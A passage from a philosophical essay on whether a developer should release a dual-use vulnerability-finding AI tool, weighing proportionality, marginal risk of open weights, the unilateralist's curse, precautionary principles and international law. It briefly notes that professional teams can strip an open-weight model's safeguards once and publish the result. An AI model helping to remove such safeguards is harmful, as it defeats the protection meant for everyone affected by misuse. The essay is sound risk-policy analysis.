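Hurka is less sure whether such harm should count in full. He thinks a person may defend herself even if her attacker will then take out his frustration on weaker victims. But he finds objections about what others will do later more persuasive when a third party intervenes in a war than when a nation defends itself. A developer releasing a product is more like the third party.

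Hurka also considers reducing a harm's weight only when the later choice affects how much harm the original act does, not when it starts a new harmful process. Coalition bombing in the Gulf War initially killed around 2,000 Iraqi civilians, and many more died from its after-effects, especially the damage to water filtration plants. Iraq's government could have prevented some of these later deaths by repairing the plants sooner, so on this view the coalition is less responsible for them. Similarly, hospital managers' failure to make an available repair would reduce the developer's responsibility, but criminals' decision to launch an attack would not. Many people would expect the opposite, since the criminals intend harm and the managers don't. Hurka finds no argument or intuition that decides between these views.

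If harm done through criminals counts in full, the two-to-one requirement permits the flaw-finder to release when *p* is at most 1.5%. If it counts for half, the limit rises to 4%, the same as for someone who decides by expected value. But if a developer has already chosen a ratio as low as two to one because other people would do the harm, she can't also discount the harm for that reason, because she would be making the same allowance twice.

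The benefits of the flaw-finder also depend on other people's choices, since maintainers have to decide to repair the flaws it finds. Hurka allows good effects to count even when they require other people to decide well. A developer who takes full credit for the repairs but only half the blame for the attacks needs to justify the difference. Perhaps criminals take on responsibility by acting wrongly, whereas maintainers who do their jobs don't reduce the developer's credit.

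### A gun seller and a publisher of research

If a customer tells a gun seller that he intends to shoot his neighbour, the seller can hardly excuse the sale by pointing out that the customer will pull the trigger. Most buyers give no such warning, but suppose one in every 10,000 guns from a shop will kill an innocent person. A seller who has sold 50,000 should expect about five deaths, even if no single sale looked suspicious. He can predict the total number of deaths better than what any one customer will do, so he has to justify the business as a whole as well as each sale.

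Scientists who publish research have less control over who uses it than a gun shop has over who buys its guns, because they can't turn away a dangerous reader. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine scientists who accidentally create a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Publishing the discovery could help people develop defences, but could also help someone build a biological weapon. But a reader would still need skill, equipment and time to make the weapon, while a gun is ready to use.

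The hosted version of the flaw-finder resembles a gun shop, because the developer can refuse users or cut them off. Open release has the disadvantages of both cases, since anyone can obtain the tool and it already works. Restrictions built into an open tool may not help much. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that ordinary users don't need the skill to remove an AI model's safeguards, because a professional team can remove them once and publish the result.

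A licence that forbids misuse does little to prevent it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) mentions allegations that people used Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, although the licence prohibited this. A developer who expects users to ignore a licence can't count on it to prevent harm. The case for giving less weight to harm from misuse also seems weakest when the developer could easily have screened users and chose not to.

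### "If we do not release it, someone else will"

The developer may argue that her decision hardly matters because a rival will release the same tool anyway. She can take this into account under McMahan's baseline for proportionality, which includes what other people would have done.

Suppose there is an 80% chance that a rival will release an identical tool at the same time, whatever the developer does. Her own release then makes a difference only in the remaining 20% of cases. Its expected net value is

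$$0.2\times(800-20{,}000p)=160-4{,}000p$$

The benefit and the harm both fall to a fifth, so the break-even point is still 4% and the two-to-one requirement gives the same limit as before. If *p* is 5%, the expected loss from her release falls from 200 units to 40. Her decision therefore matters less, but a release that would have been bad without the rival is still bad. If the rival were certain to release the tool, the developer's release would add neither benefit nor harm, and she could not cite the tool's usefulness as a reason for releasing it.

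The argument can succeed when the rival's release would differ from hers. In the following table, *p* is 2%. The last two rows assume that substitutes for the tool reach criminals and maintainers to different extents.

| Without the developer's release | Added benefit | Added expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody releases a similar tool | 1,000 | 600 |
| A rival has an 80% chance of releasing an identical tool | 200 | 120 |
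| 80% of the harm would happen anyway, but only 20% of the benefit | 800 | 120 |
| 80% of the benefit would happen anyway, but only 20% of the harm | 200 | 480 |

Release meets the two-to-one requirement only in the third row, where criminals can already do most of the damage and maintainers lack the means to prevent it. In the last row, substitutes make release worse, because maintainers have mostly found another tool and criminals have not.

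Safeguards can make a similar difference. Suppose *p* is 5%, the rival plans an open release, and a hosted service would add nothing once an open version was available. If the developer does nothing, the expected loss is 160 units. If she offers the hosted service and it attracts enough customers to cut the chance of the rival's release from 80% to 40%, the expected gain is 220. This is a good reason to offer the hosted service, but not to copy the rival's open release.

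Timing matters because rivals seldom release identical tools at the same time. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites research finding that open-weight models are consistently 6 to 12 months behind the leading closed ones. A company that publishes its leading model's weights today may therefore give people a capability months earlier than they would otherwise have had it. Whether this does more good than harm depends on how well maintainers and criminals would each use those months.

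It can also be hard to tell whether a rival's product is a substitute. Özcan and colleagues contrast Anthropic, which flagged its closed model Opus 4 as potentially posing a high risk of helping people to make weapons of mass destruction, with DeepSeek, which published the weights of an updated R1 that scored higher on aggregate benchmarks. They call the two models functionally similar, but acknowledge that the benchmarks don't match Anthropic's measures of risk. A model that scores higher on those benchmarks can still give less help with a weapon.

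Correctly predicting that a rival will release a technology anyway may not excuse releasing it. Few people would think a contract killing is permissible because another killer might have taken the job. The forum post *Marginal risk is BS* says that "everyone else is doing it" is sometimes an acceptable excuse, but doubts that it excuses putting everyone's lives at risk. It also argues that this reasoning makes it harder for companies to agree that none of them will build an unacceptably dangerous system. If two companies would each hold back as long as the other did, both may go ahead only because each predicts that the other will.

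### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

In the debate about open weights, people usually discuss these comparisons in terms of marginal risk, the risk a release adds compared with what people could already do without it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a framework for assessing marginal risk, and *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists its six steps. An assessor specifies the threat, examines the risk that exists without open models, and examines the existing defences. She presents evidence of the risk that publishing the weights would add, considers how hard it would be to defend against that added risk, and states her uncertainties and assumptions.

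Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the research available in 2024 was insufficient to characterise the marginal risk of misuse in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) nevertheless describes a high-level consensus that greater openness should be judged by its marginal risk. OpenAI applied this standard in 2025 to its open-weight model gpt-oss. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), the company gave more weight than in earlier releases to what the model would add to existing technologies, because it could do little to intervene after publishing the weights.

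This approach can help when an effect cannot be measured. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, note that people can sometimes compare two risks without knowing the absolute probability of either. If criminals already have a program that finds every flaw the flaw-finder would, releasing the flaw-finder gives them almost nothing new, whether *p* is 0.01% or 5%. But if their program finds only half of those flaws, nobody may know whether the other half includes the one that would start a chain of failures.

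Williams and colleagues mainly criticise comparisons with competitors, which some AI companies' safety policies allow as a reason to relax safeguards. A company may overestimate a rival's model or fail to notice the rival's safeguards. Even an accurate comparison may leave out harms that depend on how many people use a product. Bad health advice from a second chatbot harms additional users even if the first gives equally bad advice. Criminals may also be able to do more with two models that have different strengths than with either alone.

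A further objection is that small additions to risk accumulate, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that the overall increase can be substantial. Suppose a test allows each release to raise the existing risk by up to 10%. If every release raises it by the full 10%, the risk is about 2.6 times its starting level after ten releases and about 6.7 times after twenty, even though each release passed the test. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* similarly complains that the gpt-oss assessment relied on a standard that keeps changing.

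*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers do not consistently say which baseline they use. The baseline can be either a world without modern AI, such as one with only the technology of 2023, or a world that includes the riskiest models already available. A fixed baseline shows how risk accumulates across releases. But if regulators also set a fixed limit on the total increase, earlier releases may reach that limit, and a later developer would have to withhold a tool that did much good and added almost no risk. Tse and colleagues suggest instead that developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend should change the threshold for release.

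The accumulation of harm over many releases is less of a problem for a proportionality judgement than for a test under which small risks don't count. If each of ten successive releases adds at least twice as much benefit as harm, the ten together do too, however large the total harm becomes. This works only if the developer measures benefit and harm from the same baseline. Suppose an existing tool already provides 90% of the flaw-finder's benefit and 80% of its harm. When *p* is 2%, releasing the flaw-finder adds 100 units of benefit and 120 of expected harm. A developer who compared the full 1,000 units of benefit with only the added 120 of harm would wrongly conclude that release was easy to justify.

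It is harder to say how responsible each contributor is for the total. McMahan imagines 1,000 people who are each about to press a button that causes the same victim a barely perceptible pain, so that together they will torture him. He tentatively thinks it would be wrong to kill all of them to prevent this, because each would add so little, but several eminent moral philosophers he consulted disagree. None of them defends pressing the button. Unlike the people in McMahan's example, developers don't want the total harm, but they too may know what the others are doing, and the fact that one contribution is small doesn't show that it is permissible.

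### The unilateralist's curse

When several people can each release a technology, one of them may do so even if most think it shouldn't be released. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. In one of their examples, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, and in 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin did. He reportedly said that a few rabbits could do little harm. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

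Suppose five developers have each built the flaw-finder and all want to do what is best for everyone. Releasing it has an expected net value of −200 units, but they estimate it at −500, −350, −200, −50 and +100. The average estimate is correct, and four of the five decide against release. The fifth releases the tool, so the outcome depends on the most optimistic developer's estimate.

If each developer has an independent probability *e* of wrongly thinking that release is beneficial, the probability that at least one of *N* developers releases the tool is

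$$1-(1-e)^N$$

If their errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 200 units, *e* is about 16%, and the probability of release is about 58% with five developers and 82% with ten. If the effects are harder to measure and the standard deviation is 1,000 units, *e* rises to about 42% and the probability of release with five developers to about 93%. The less the developers know about a harmful tool, the more likely one of them is to release it, even though none of them is biased towards release.

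The simplest remedy is for the developers to share their evidence before anyone acts. Bostrom and colleagues note that this can be slow, that the developers may not know who the others are, and that they may still disagree afterwards. Sometimes the evidence is itself dangerous, as with the HIV variant.

A developer who can't consult the others can still take their probable views into account. Her decision matters only if nobody else releases the tool, which would suggest that the others all expect it to do harm. She should therefore require a more favourable estimate than if she alone could release it. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually make the necessary calculations. The forum post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* is more optimistic, and points out that the curse in its original form affects only people who act on their own impression without considering what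 the others' decisions not to release would suggest.

In the post's example, 15 people each have a 75% chance of judging correctly whether publishing a paper would be good or bad. If they all reason strategically and cannot communicate, each person who thinks publication is good should publish with a probability of only about 15%.

| How the 15 people decide | Chance of publishing a harmful paper | Chance of suppressing a beneficial one |
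|---|---|---|
| Each follows her own impression | about 99% | almost 0% |
| Each allows for the others' likely views | about 43% | about 18% |
| They take a majority vote | about 2% | about 2% |

Voting works best here, but it requires people to agree on who may vote and to respect the result. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among those able to act may leave out people who once considered the project, judged it harmful and never developed the means to carry it out. It also leaves out most of the people the decision will affect. If the voters are companies that would all profit from release, their errors won't be independent, and the majority may just reflect a bias they share.

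Developers can also defer to existing laws or institutions, but if each country makes its own law, the country with the most permissive law may decide for the rest. Sometimes people can create a new procedure instead. In 1974 American microbiologists suspended research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. They held the Asilomar conference in February 1975 and agreed on guidelines for continuing. The suspension delayed research that might have been useful.

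Requiring everyone's consent would create the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic person would decide for all. For example, five regulators might each be able to veto a tool whose release would bring a gain of 200 units. If the errors in their estimates of that gain had a standard deviation of 200, there would be a 58% chance of a mistaken veto. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as another form of the unilateralist's curse, and mention the veto powers of the permanent members of the UN Security Council.

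The main objection to restraining unilateral action comes from history. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasises Bostrom and colleagues' concession that more conformity might not have made the past better. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers even though most people with access to them presumably opposed doing so, and the papers revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of unilateral action better than its failures, and that in the past other pressures may have made people too reluctant to act alone. Such pressures are probably weak at a company whose rivals are racing to release similar products. Before releasing something that no one can withdraw, a developer who thinks the others are too cautious can still ask why they held back.

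## Precautionary principles and when they forbid release

A developer may be able to describe a possible catastrophe without having a useful estimate of its probability. She may then be unable to decide whether to release a technology by comparing expected harm with expected good. She might be able to decide by using a precautionary principle, which does not require scientific proof of the harm. Such principles range from the weakest, which forbid hardly any releases, to the strongest, which seem to forbid both releasing a technology and withholding it.

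### From Jonas to Wingspread

The philosopher Hans Jonas gave an early defence of precaution in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979. He argued that technology had extended the effects of human action so far that ethics had to take the distant future into account. Since nobody can predict that future reliably, he wanted people to give a bad prognosis priority over a good one when the stakes are very high. He reasoned that people can live without the greatest good but not with the greatest evil. He would allow a leader to stake everything to avert a catastrophe, but not to bring about an improvement. By this standard, it would be wrong to release a technology that might destroy humanity, even if it would probably make everyone rich.

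Governments adopted precaution to deal with narrower problems. In the 1970s, West German lawmakers restricted substances suspected of damaging forests, although the evidence was inconclusive. The English term "precautionary principle" translates the German *Vorsorgeprinzip*. One motive for such rules, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, was that decision makers had often ignored early warnings of preventable damage.

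Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, is the best-known formulation of the precautionary principle. Where there is a danger of serious or irreversible harm to the environment, it forbids governments to use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing cost-effective protection. A government may still decline to act because a measure costs too much.

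The Wingspread Statement, which a meeting of environmentalists issued in 1998, goes further. It calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if scientists have not fully established some cause-and-effect relationships. It does not require the harm to be serious or the measures to be cost-effective, and it places the burden of proof on those who propose the activity.

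If we extend these environmental texts to software, Rio would not let a government refuse to regulate the flaw-finder merely because nobody has proved that it could set off a chain of failures. Wingspread would require some precaution, but a staged release might be enough. Neither text clearly requires anyone to withhold the tool. The United Nations World Charter for Nature of 1982 is stricter. It holds that activities "should not proceed" where people do not fully understand their potential adverse effects, which would forbid the flaw-finder and almost every other new technology.

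### Harm, knowledge and remedy

In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Steel calls the three parts that these formulations share a "tripod": a harm condition, a knowledge condition and a recommended precaution. Changing any of them produces a different principle. The table applies four versions to the flaw-finder, assuming that its chain of failures would be catastrophic and irreversible.

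| Harm | Knowledge | Remedy | Result for the flaw-finder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible harm | It is possible | Ban the activity | No release |
| Catastrophe | There is a scientifically plausible mechanism | Phase out the activity or restrict it significantly | Hosted service or no release |
| Irreversible harm | There is some scientific evidence | Substitute an alternative if feasible | Hosted service, if tests find such evidence |
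| Serious or irreversible damage | Certainty is lacking | Do not use uncertainty to delay cost-effective measures | No definite restriction |

Precautionary principles also differ in whether they require precautions or only permit them. Some do not limit precautions to cost-effective measures. According to *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, Terje Aven's version holds that when its conditions are met, people should either take precautions or not carry out the activity.

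The knowledge condition matters most for unmeasurable effects. Hopster observes that scholars seem to agree that precaution requires a realistic possibility of harm, not a far-fetched fantasy. The flaw-finder's developer can explain how one exploited flaw might disable systems that others depend on, so the tool's danger is more than a bare possibility. But deciding whether a possibility is realistic requires some idea of how likely it is, so precautionary principles reduce the need for probabilities but don't remove it.

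How much evidence of safety is enough depends partly on values. If wrongly treating a tool as safe would do much more damage than wrongly treating it as dangerous, it makes sense to demand stronger evidence. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk. As Steel reports, critics object that accepting a hypothesis is different from acting as if it were true. This objection matters less to a developer, who can remain undecided about whether the tool is safe but still has to decide whether to release it.

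### Maximin and its limits

Several philosophers have tried to turn precaution into a decision rule by using maximin, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. For the flaw-finder it gives a clear answer:

| Option | If the tool is safe | If it sets off the chain | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | 800 | −19,200 | −19,200 |
| Hosted service | 600 | −1,400 | −1,400 |
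| No release | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Maximin forbids open release however small *p* is, as long as the developer takes the chain seriously as a possibility. It also forbids the hosted service, even though the service has a positive expected value at every estimate of *p*. Applied without restrictions, maximin would forbid almost anything useful that might go badly wrong.

Stephen Gardiner restricts maximin to a narrow class of decisions, using conditions from John Rawls's theory of justice. The people deciding must have no reliable probabilities, they must care little about gains above the minimum they can guarantee, and the other options must have outcomes they cannot accept. In Steel's restatement, the precaution must also be certain to prevent the catastrophe. Consider a chemical that keeps cut flowers fresh for an extra day but might, with a probability nobody can estimate, poison a city's water.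 If doing without the chemical would cause no harm, the city has good reason to refuse it.

The flaw-finder fits these conditions poorly. The estimates of *p* are too wide to settle the decision, but they put the chain's probability at no more than 5%. It is also hard to claim that people care little about a net benefit of 800 units. Gardiner's principle therefore probably does not forbid releasing the flaw-finder.

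Steel objects that Gardiner's conditions make the decision so easy that many other rules recommend the same choice as maximin. The conditions therefore give little indication of which rule to follow when a precaution is expensive or might fail. *There is no core to precaution* objects to the search for a single rule. It describes several precautionary practices in navigation, argues that together they match people's intuitions better than Gardiner's principle does, and denies that anyone can rank them from weak to strong.

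Maximin also has a rival, minimax regret, which picks the option whose greatest possible shortfall from the best available result is smallest. Suppose the chain caused a loss of only 1,000 units under the hosted service, not 2,000. The service's worst outcome would then be a net loss of 400 units, so maximin would still select no release. But the developer's greatest regret would be 400 units if she chose the hosted service and 800 if she released nothing and the tool turned out to be safe. Minimax regret therefore selects the hosted service. Both rules have supporters as interpretations of precaution, and neither requires probabilities.

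*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons people may have for concentrating on the worst case. One is ambiguity aversion, which means deciding pessimistically because one cannot assign sharp probabilities. The other is risk avoidance, which means giving worse outcomes more weight because they are worse. If tests showed that *p* was exactly 1%, a developer who was averse only to ambiguity would have no further reason for pessimism and could release the tool, but one who wanted to avoid risk might still refuse. So only ambiguity aversion makes the lack of a measurement itself a reason to withhold the tool.

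### The charge of paralysis

Maximin favoured withholding the flaw-finder only because withholding had no bad outcome. Suppose again that criminals might exploit a hidden flaw and cause 20,000 units of damage, and that maintainers will find the flaw in time only if the developer releases the tool openly.

| Option | Worst outcome before | Worst outcome now |
|---|---|---|
| Open release | −19,200 | −19,200 |
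| No release | 0 | −20,000 |

Maximin now requires release, but it would require withholding again if the criminals could cause only 19,000 units of damage. It doesn't matter which disaster is more likely, so the verdict can depend on a small difference between two uncertain estimates of damage, or on which disasters somebody happened to think of.

A principle that forbids any option that might lead to catastrophe fails differently, because it forbids both releasing a technology and withholding it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made this objection in his 2005 book *Laws of Fear*, writing that the precautionary principle threatens to paralyse people by "forbidding regulation, inaction, and every step in between". He argued that people overlook this because they tend to fix on one danger at a time. Weak versions of the principle avoid this objection, but critics consider them trivial, since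 no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking precautions. Steel calls this pair of criticisms the dilemma objection.

He finds several common replies inadequate. One is to ignore threats that fall below a set standard of evidence. This removes far-fetched dangers, but the principle still contradicts itself when the activity and the precaution both pose dangers that meet the standard.

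Per Sandin suggests applying the precautionary principle only to the danger that is salient in a given context. For example, when a surgeon prescribes antibiotics to prevent infection, the principle would apply to the infection and not to the evolution of resistant bacteria. Steel replies that anyone choosing a policy on antibiotics should consider resistance. Similarly, an opponent of release cannot leave out the criminals by saying that the discussion is about the tool's dangers.

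Another reply relies on the idea that people have a stronger duty not to do harm than to prevent it. Steel points out that governments act when they regulate, so the stronger duty also covers harm caused by regulation. This objection has less force against a company that declines to publish its own program. But a moral reason for the company to withhold the program would not automatically justify a government in forcing it to.

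Sunstein objects to precautionary rules that consider only one side of a decision, but he accepts what he calls an Anti-Catastrophe Principle for potentially catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities. Under this principle, regulators would choose the least costly means of reducing those risks.

### Steel's reply

Steel accepts that uncertainty should not be a reason for inaction in the face of serious threats, but he treats this as a constraint on choosing rules: people should avoid decision rules that scientific uncertainty can paralyse. He also requires precautions to be proportionate, in a different sense from proportionality in war. A precaution must be consistent, meaning that the version of the precautionary principle used to justify it must not also count against it. Among consistent precautions, the less costly are preferable on grounds of efficiency.

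On one version of the precautionary principle, a scientifically plausible mechanism for catastrophe justifies significantly restricting an activity. If a catastrophe is any loss of at least 10,000 units, this version counts against openly releasing the flaw-finder. If the criminals' attack is plausible, it also counts against withholding the tool from everyone, so it cannot consistently justify doing so.

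The hosted service may pass. A chain of failures under it would cause only 2,000 units of harm, and if hosted access were enough for maintainers to find the hidden flaw, neither route would lead to a catastrophe. If there were no threat from criminals, complete withholding would also be consistent, but the hosted service would still be more efficient. Compared with a safe open release, it gives up 200 units of net benefit, while withholding gives up 800.

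This answers Sunstein's objection when a safer form of release exists, because the principle then no longer forbids every option. It helps less when the developer must choose between open release and no release, and either could plausibly end in catastrophe. She could then try a version with a stricter knowledge condition. If engineers have seen the tool start a small chain of failures on an isolated network, and nobody has comparable evidence about the criminals, a version that requires such evidence would consistently support withholding the tool.

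The freedom to choose a version of the principle is also a weakness. Someone who already wants to withhold a technology can look for a standard of evidence that the dangers of release meet and the dangers of withholding don't. Steel's constraints exclude some standards but don't determine exactly how much evidence to require. When the evidence for both sets of dangers is equally good, no standard will separate them. Steel accepts that the principle cannot justify an action when no version consistently recommends it, and suggests the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 as a possible example.

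### The argument from ruin

Another answer to the charge of paralysis is to reserve precaution for the worst harms. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) do this in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* with the concept of ruin, a loss from which a system cannot recover. A gambler who has lost everything cannot win it back, and an extinct species cannot return. They think policymakers should use ordinary risk management for local, recoverable harm, and the precautionary principle for harm that could spread through a whole system and destroy it.

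One part of their argument concerns repetition. If each of *n* independent gambles has a probability *r* of causing ruin, the probability that at least one does is

$$1-(1-r)^n$$

If each gamble carries a one in 10,000 risk of ruin, the chance of ruin is about 10% after 1,000 gambles, 63% after 10,000 and over 99% after 50,000. Taleb and colleagues conclude that people must treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable, because a reason for accepting one such gamble is also a reason for accepting the next.

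This is a good objection to a policy of accepting every small risk of extinction, but its conclusion is too strong. The probability of extinction approaches certainty only if the gambles continue indefinitely and the risk does not fall fast enough. If the first gamble carried a risk of one in 10,000 and people learned enough from each gamble to halve the risk of the next, the total risk could never exceed one in 5,000.

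Taleb and colleagues also count a harm as infinite if it lasts forever. Multiplying an infinite harm by any probability above zero gives an infinite expected harm, which no finite benefit can outweigh. If this were right, nobody would need to estimate the probability of ruin, and an unmeasurable effect could justify forbidding a release just as easily as a measured one.

But if there is any chance that withholding a technology would lead to extinction, perhaps because people would need it to stop a pandemic, then withholding it has an infinite expected harm too, and we can't compare the two options by expected harm. Taleb and colleagues say that people can treat some risks as having practically zero probability, because the Earth has survived natural variations for more than three billion years. But any probability above zero, however small, still gives an infinite expected harm. If they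 may disregard such a probability, a developer may ask to do the same for her own technology, and she would then need the probability estimate that the argument was supposed to make unnecessary. It is also far from obvious that the loss of humanity's future is infinite rather than enormous.

They use the example of crossing a road to answer the objection that their principle would cause paralysis. A pedestrian risks her own life, but her death doesn't make other deaths more likely, so crossing involves no risk of general ruin. They exempt vaccines, antibiotics on a limited scale, and small amounts of nuclear energy, whose dangers scientists have studied extensively, for the same reason. They would severely limit genetically modified crops, which can crossbreed with wild plants and spread beyond anyone's control.

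"The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)" rejects the defence that genetically modified crops have caused no global ruin so far, comparing it to calling Russian roulette safe after surviving one round. The comparison is partly right, because thirty years without ruin, taken alone, would rule out with 95% confidence only an annual risk above about 9.5%. But scientists also have evidence about how particular crops grow and what their proteins do. A plant's ability to spread does not by itself show that it could realistically destroy the world's ecosystems or food supply.

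"The Precautionary Principle", by Nassim Taleb and colleagues, is weaker on famine. It calls it deceitful to defend modified crops by citing hunger, and compares this to urging people to escape poverty by playing Russian roulette. Some of its examples do point to safer alternatives, such as adding vitamins to food instead of growing a modified rice that provides them. That is a good argument where the alternatives work, but where they don't, the comparison should still include the danger of doing without the technology.

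Taleb and colleagues also warn against countering a threat with a new intervention, because the intervention's indirect effects may create a threat of the same kind. They generally prefer to remove the cause of the danger. This gives them a reason not to release a hazardous tool as protection against criminals. Their presumption against intervening is sensible when the tool is poorly understood and people can reduce the original danger in another way, but it does not show that intervening is always worse.

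Their most useful argument is that people who distrust scientific models should be more cautious, not less, because greater uncertainty makes extreme outcomes more likely. Suppose a system can survive any disturbance up to a limit four standard deviations above the expected disturbance. If disturbances follow a normal distribution, the chance of exceeding the limit is about 0.003%. If the standard deviation is really twice as large, the chance is about 2.3%, some 700 times higher, even though the expected disturbance is the same.

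For someone who decides by expected value, uncertainty about a probability does not in itself support caution. A developer who knows that *p* is 2.5% and one who thinks it equally likely to be 0% or 5% both have an expected loss of 500 units from the chain. So scepticism supports caution when it raises the probability assigned to outcomes beyond a point of no return, and a wide range of estimates is not enough.

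Taleb and colleagues' principle would forbid releasing the flaw-finder only if the chain of events could do irreversible damage on a scale that nobody could recover from. Connected computer systems can fail together, much as financial firms did in 2008, but a loss of 20,000 units, however painful, would not end civilisation. In that case, on Taleb and colleagues' account, the developer should weigh costs and benefits.

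### Peterson's incoherence proof

Sunstein argues that precaution can forbid every option in a particular decision. Peterson (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, makes the more general claim that no version of the principle can reasonably guide decisions that may lead to fatal outcomes. His argument is a formal proof that the principle is inconsistent with other requirements on rational choice. "Fatal" covers any outcome bad enough to trigger the principle, even if nobody dies.

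Peterson proves two theorems. The more powerful one uses the following conditions, which Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, sets out:

- Precaution: if two acts could have equally bad fatal outcomes, and the probability is not negligible and is sufficiently higher for one act, the other act is preferable.
- The Archimedean condition: if an act becomes more likely to have a worse non-fatal outcome instead of a better one, some reduction in the likelihood of a fatal outcome exactly makes up for this.
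- Dominance: people do not prefer an act to another that yields at least as good an outcome whatever happens.
- Total order: people can rank all acts, and their rankings contain no cycles.

Peterson shows that nobody can satisfy all four. His framework compares likelihoods without assigning them numbers, but putting numbers on two versions of the flaw-finder shows where the conflict comes from. Version B is less likely to cause disaster, but it often fails to do any good.

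| Tool | Chance of gaining 800 | Chance of no gain or loss | Chance of losing 19,200 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 96% | 0% | 4% | 0 |
| Version B | 72% | 25% | 3% | 0 |

Someone who decides by expected value is indifferent between the two tools, because the lower chance of disaster exactly offsets the poorer performance. The Archimedean condition guarantees that such an exchange exists. But if the difference between 4% and 3% is large enough for precaution to apply, she must prefer B. If it isn't, she can make similar exchanges that reduce the chance to 2% and then 1%. Consistent rankings require her to be indifferent between the first tool and the last, but precaution eventually requires her to prefer the last.

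Peterson concludes that we should give up the precaution condition, at least as a rule for choosing between acts. Boyer-Kassem would give up the Archimedean condition instead. He argues that some outcomes count as fatal because large ordinary benefits cannot compensate for them, so supporters of precaution never had a reason to accept that condition. He maintained his objections in a reply to Peterson, *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* (2017).

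He also objects that Peterson's conditions require a list of possible outcomes, whereas precaution may be most important when people cannot list them all. This objection does not support the argument from unmeasurable effects, which starts from a harm that people can name. Another objection is that Peterson's version of precaution compares only the most likely fatal outcome of each act. It could favour a tool with five separate routes to disaster, each with a probability of 2%, over one with a single 3% route, even though the first tool is more likely to cause a disaster overall.

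*Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart 2024) extends both of Peterson's results to people who cannot compare all likelihoods or rank all outcomes. Stewart's generalisation of the simpler theorem needs only two conditions. The first requires people to reject an act that is more likely to be fatal, and to treat both acts as permissible when they are equally likely to be fatal. The second requires people to choose the act with the better chance of a good result when everything else is equal. These conditions conflict if two tools have the same chance of causing disaster but one finds more flaws.

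A supporter of precaution can easily avoid this conflict by letting ordinary benefits decide between equally dangerous tools, and Stewart acknowledges that some supporters may take this view. His generalisation of the other theorem is harder to answer, because it assumes only weakened forms of the Archimedean condition. But someone who denies that ordinary benefits can ever make up for a greater chance of catastrophe would presumably reject those too.

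The theorems therefore show that keeping a strict version of precaution means refusing any non-negligible increase in the chance of catastrophe, no matter how much ordinary good it would bring. They do not show that precaution contradicts itself. This refusal may be reasonable when the catastrophe is human extinction, but it is much harder to accept for the flaw-finder, where the disaster and the benefits are already measured in the same units.

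### A duty under international law

The lawyers Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that states already have a legal duty to regulate AI development because it might cause human extinction. They base this duty on the precautionary principle combined with the right to life in human rights treaties. They acknowledge that experts disagree about whether the threat exists and how likely it is.

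Some writers argue that precaution has spread from environmental law to public health and dangerous technologies, and that it can require action as well as justify it. In 2011, a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea linked precaution to states' duty to take proper care. That duty applied to seabed mining when evidence was insufficient but there were "plausible indications of potential risks". The European Court of Human Rights relied partly on precaution in 2009 when it held that Romania had failed to assess certain industrial dangers and inform the public.

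The rest of the argument is based on the right to life, which requires states to protect people from reasonably foreseeable threats, including some from private companies or natural disasters. In 2019, the United Nations Human Rights Committee endorsed a precautionary approach to environmental threats to life. Druzin and colleagues infer that states must also assess the dangers of AI and put laws and supervision in place to control them.

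The sources they cite are not conclusive. A World Trade Organization panel observed in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a principle of general or customary law. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst argued in 2007 that, in general international law, the principle applied only to the environment. The committee's endorsement was also about the environment, and its comments interpret the treaty but do not bind states as a court judgment would. States plausibly have a duty to investigate a credible threat to many lives, but it is less certain that they have a specific precautionary duty covering AI.

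Druzin and colleagues also use very different standards for when precaution is justified. They describe the risk of extinction as generally agreed to be above zero, but a probability above zero is a much lower standard than plausible indications of danger. The warnings they cite from AI researchers are a better basis for precaution. In a 2022 survey, over a third of researchers believed that AI could cause a catastrophe at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Such opinions may justify investigation and supervision even if they don't establish a probability.

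Under one strict reading of the precautionary principle, states should not authorise AI products until people fully understand their potential adverse effects. This reverses the burden of proof. Its proponents admit that this reading does not yet have enough international support, and in a 2010 decision on a dispute over pulp mills, the International Court of Justice declined to read a precautionary approach as reversing the burden of proof. Many useful technologies also could not meet this standard.

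Their use of proportionality has a similar gap. They argue that no aim of AI research could justify losing control of the technology and causing human extinction. Even if this is accepted, a state deciding whether to permit a system has to judge the risk of that outcome on the available evidence, and the state cannot tell from this claim how small the risk must be.

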